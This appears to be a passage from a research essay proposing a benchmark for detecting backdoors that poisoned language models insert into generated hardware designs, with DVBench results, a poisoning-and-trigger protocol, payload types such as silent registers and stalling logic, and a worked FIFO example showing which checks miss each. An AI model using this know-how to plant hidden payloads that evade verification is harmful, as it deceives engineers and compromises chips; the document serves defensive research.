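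A task counts as solved only if the testbench accepts the correct circuit, catches all ten faulty ones and reaches at least 90% line, condition, branch and toggle coverage. The agent's own model of the circuit must also predict the circuit's outputs exactly. The table shows the best result, from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Testbench compiled | 95 of 95 tasks |
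| Accepted the correct circuit | 90 of 95 |
| Reached 90% on all four coverage measures | 35 of 95 |
| Caught all ten faulty versions | 53 of 95 |
| Met every requirement | 20 of 95 |
| Average share of faulty versions caught | 85.8% |

Of the 35 testbenches with high coverage, 10 still missed at least one fault. In one task, which involved a FIFO, the agent's testbench made 16,423 comparisons without a false alarm and met all the coverage thresholds, but caught only 4 of the 10 faulty versions. In one version it missed, the FIFO accepts data the whole time the clock is high, instead of only when the clock rises. The testbench changed the data only while the clock was low, so the fault never showed, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have exposed it.

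Another faulty version of this FIFO can drop a word that equals the one before it. Two random 32-bit words match only once in 4.3 billion pairs on average, so random tests almost never trigger this fault. But an engineer could think of testing repeated data because it is common in real use. The engineer has no similar reason to test an arbitrary value chosen by an attacker, so even a perfect DVBench score would be weak evidence of an ability to detect Trojans.

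### A benchmark for hidden behavior

All these projects measure how well tests find wrong outputs. None of them includes backdoored models, circuits that are merely slow or registers that affect no output. A benchmark that covers these could work as follows:

1. The organizers train models in pairs from the same starting model. One model in each pair gets some poisoned examples, and the other gets clean versions of the same examples.
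2. They give both models the same requests, with and without the prompt trigger.
3. They check which circuits actually contain the payload, since a backdoor doesn't act every time and can also act without its trigger.
4. They mix the harmful and clean circuits and pass them to the detection tools without revealing how many are harmful.
5. They score each combination of model, prompt and payload separately.

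The clean model's answers to prompts with the trigger are an important control, because they show whether the word alone changes a circuit's speed.

A tool should have to support its verdict, because language models that review code often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

| Payload | Effect | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-input | Wrong output for very few inputs | An input that produces the wrong output |
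| Always slow | Correct outputs, longer clock period | A delay outside the clean model's range |
| Slow on rare inputs | Correct outputs that occasionally arrive late | An input and the number of cycles it takes |
| Silent | Extra storage that affects no output | The name of the register |

Hiding the number of harmful circuits has a precedent. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) mixed clean and Trojan-infected versions of eight standard circuits and withheld the details of the Trojans. They also rearranged the gates without changing what the circuits did. A graph neural network detector found nearly 100% of the Trojans in the original infected circuits, but between 0% and 80% after the rearrangement, depending on the circuit and the rearrangement method.

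The results on clean circuits cast doubt even on the 80% figure. The detector flagged 80% of the clean versions of one circuit and 40–45% of the clean versions of two others. All three belong to the group in which it found the most Trojans, so some of its apparent successes may reflect a tendency to flag those circuits whether or not they contain a Trojan. A single average would have hidden these differences between circuits. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024), a longer account of the same benchmark, acknowledges that the benchmark needs larger circuits and circuits with memory.

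Averages across payloads can also mislead. Suppose a method catches 95% of the backdoors carrying each of three payloads, but none carrying a fourth, silent payload. Its average across the four is 71%, but an attacker who knows the method can choose the silent payload every time.

Each combination needs enough circuits to give a useful estimate. If a tool catches 90 of 100 harmful circuits, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it raises no alarms on 300 clean circuits, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. These figures assume independent circuits, so 300 versions of one queue would not be enough. A scanner that judges whole models also needs to be tested on many models, because one that raises no alarms on 20 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of 14%.

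The results should also include computing time, hours of manual work and the number of unfinished proofs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a study of Trojans in the standard gates of manufactured chips, reports hits, misses and false alarms separately for each manufacturing process, along with the time spent. One computing step took an hour for the oldest process and 20 hours for the newest, while manual review took two to four hours for each. Readers can tell from these times that the computing step will become a problem on newer chips.

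Finally, the organizers should publish some triggers and payloads for development and keep others secret for scoring. The secret set should include triggers in functional wording, since Yang and colleagues leave these to future work and their defence probably wouldn't stop such triggers. The backdoored models should stay on the organizers' machines, where the detection tools can query them a fixed number of times. This keeps the scoring set secret and prevents the harmful models from spreading.

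### One FIFO through every stage

The following example is constructed. Its outcomes follow from how the methods work, and no study has measured them.

An engineer requests a queue for sixteen 32-bit words that raises `valid` within two cycles whenever it holds a word. A clean model writes a correct version, and a backdoored model writes four others:

- The rare-input version counts one particular word but never stores it.
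- The always-slow version finds the number of stored words by adding up 16 "occupied" bits one after another in every cycle, instead of keeping a count.
- The stalling version holds back one particular word for 1,000 cycles and then delivers it correctly.
- The silent version also copies each incoming word into an extra register marked `keep`.

The first check is a simulation in which the testbench writes 10,000 random words, waits for each to come out and compares it with the original. The chance that the test uses any particular word is about 1 in 430,000, so all five versions pass.

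A search for logic that almost never acts then finds two comparisons that have never been true, one in the rare-input version and one in the stalling version. The engineer tests each version with the word that would make its comparison true. The rare-input version returns the slot's old contents, which exposes the fault. The stalling version returns the right word, but late, so the test catches it only because the engineer has now added a time limit. The search also flags the clean version's protection against writing to a full queue, because the first test never tried such a write. A short test shows that this is a false alarm.

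An equivalence check finds the dropped word within a few cycles, without the search. The engineer compares each version with a simple reference queue, reading from both only when both have a word ready. For the always-slow version, the induction step fails at first because the solver can start with occupied bits that don't match the reference's count. The proof succeeds once the engineer requires them to match. The silent and stalling versions also pass, since this comparison doesn't measure how long a word takes to arrive.

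A separate rule covers the delay by requiring `valid` to rise within two cycles whenever the queue holds a word. When the engineer uses the solver to try to prove this rule, the solver finds a case where the stalling version holds a word back for longer.

Synthesis with a tight clock target exposes the always-slow version if that version's shortest clock period is well outside the range for the clean model's queues. If the synthesis tool restructures the chain of additions into a fast circuit, no slowdown remains, and the organizers should remove this circuit from the always-slow group. The silent version adds 32 flip-flops to about 525, a 6% increase that a 10% area threshold would miss.

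In the silent version, tracing backward from the outputs reaches every register except the copy. When the engineer removes `keep` and synthesizes the code again, the copy disappears.

| Stage | Rare-input | Always slow | Stalling | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Search, then a test with a time limit | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Equivalence check of the words | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
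| Proof of the two-cycle limit | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Timing after synthesis | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Trace from the outputs | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A detector that reads the code might flag the two odd comparisons and the `keep` attribute, but it would probably pass the always-slow version. Varying the prompt, by contrast, tests whether a suspected word makes the model write the payload.

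### Objections

Planted backdoors may be easier to find than real ones, and the available evidence supports this worry. In Mahmud's study, language models missed three times as many real mistakes as artificial ones, and in the experiment by Sarihi and colleagues, rearranging the gates defeated a detector that had seemed nearly perfect. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, because a method that misses planted faults will presumably miss subtler ones too, but catching every planted fault is only a minimum standard. Organizers can make the test harder by having several independent teams plant the faults. They can also report detection separately for triggers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, so readers can see where a method begins to fail.

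Reference designs take a lot of expert work. Building DVBench's 95 tasks, with their specifications, testbenches and faulty versions, involved 19 experts over three months. If they all worked full time, that is about 0.6 months of expert work per task. One reference can be used to check every circuit that any model writes for that task, but references can be wrong. Bhadra found that the reference for one of RTLLM's dividers fails its own testbench when it divides 123 by 123. Tracing a covert register requires no reference, and measuring a slow circuit requires only a baseline from clean models. The work of writing a reference is hardest to avoid when checking for rare wrong outputs in large designs, where it may take as long as designing the circuit.

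A published test can become training data, and people can tune their methods to it. Bhadra revised ten of GateTruth's testbenches specifically to reach a kill rate of 95%, up from a median of 77.5%. After Bhadra corrected the scoring, seven of the ten were below 95%, partly because their earlier success had come from wrongly excluded mutants. To check whether models had memorized DVBench, Qian and colleagues hid parts of its specifications, and the models reproduced at most 5% of the missing passages exactly. This suggests little memorization so far, but future models may train on the ten faulty versions printed in their paper.

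Secrecy helps, but it makes the benchmark harder to check. CVDP's developers withhold its reference designs to keep them out of training data, so Bhadra couldn't measure the kill rates of its tests. An independent auditor with access to the secret set could measure them. A secret set also becomes less useful over time, because every score reveals a little about it. The organizers should limit how often each team can submit a tool, publish each secret set once they have replaced it, and report the public and secret scores side by side. If a tool catches 95% of the published payloads but only 40% of the secret ones, its developers have mostly fitted it to the published set.
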